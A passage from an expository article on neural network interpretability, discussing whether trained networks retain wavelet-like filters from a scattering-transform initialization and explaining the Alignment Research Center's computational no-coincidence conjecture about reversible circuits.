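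Zhang and colleagues measured a milder effect than they describe when they say that ordinary training generally loses the algorithm. True wavelets have an average value of zero. After training, the typical filter in the networks initialized with the algorithm still had an average fairly close to zero, even without the penalty. The worst filters drifted further from zero as the training data grew, and the penalty limited the drift. Filters in the randomly initialized network did not meet the zero-average condition at all.

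Wavelet-like filters don't prove that the network still computes the scattering transform. The original algorithm applies its filters to each channel separately, but training allowed the network to combine channels, so it could keep every filter recognisable and still combine their responses in a new way. The filter measurements don't test for this, which would require predicting what happens when someone changes the network's internal signals.

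#### The no-coincidence conjecture

More broadly, a network's unusual behaviour should arguably have some explanation, even if its weights look disordered. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a precise version of this idea called the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

A reversible circuit on 3n bits maps each input string to an output of the same length, and no two inputs share an output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs whose last n bits are all zero. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2ⁿ such cases. For n = 10, that is about 1,000, so a random circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

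The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no such cases, there is a reason that a computer can check efficiently. More exactly, some fast checking procedure should accept a suitable explanation for every circuit with this property, but accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The second condition rules out a procedure that accepts everything. The explanation's length must grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

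By analogy, a trained network that answers thousands of new sums correctly is very unlikely to have got its weights by chance, so we might expect there to be a reason for its success. But the conjecture is unproven, and it is about a particular property of circuits, not about neural networks.

It would also provide much less than a clean algorithm in the sense used here, because an explanation that a computer can check may be as long as the network itself, or longer. For a network that has memorised a million unrelated facts, the explanation might be little more than a list of those facts and where the weights store them.
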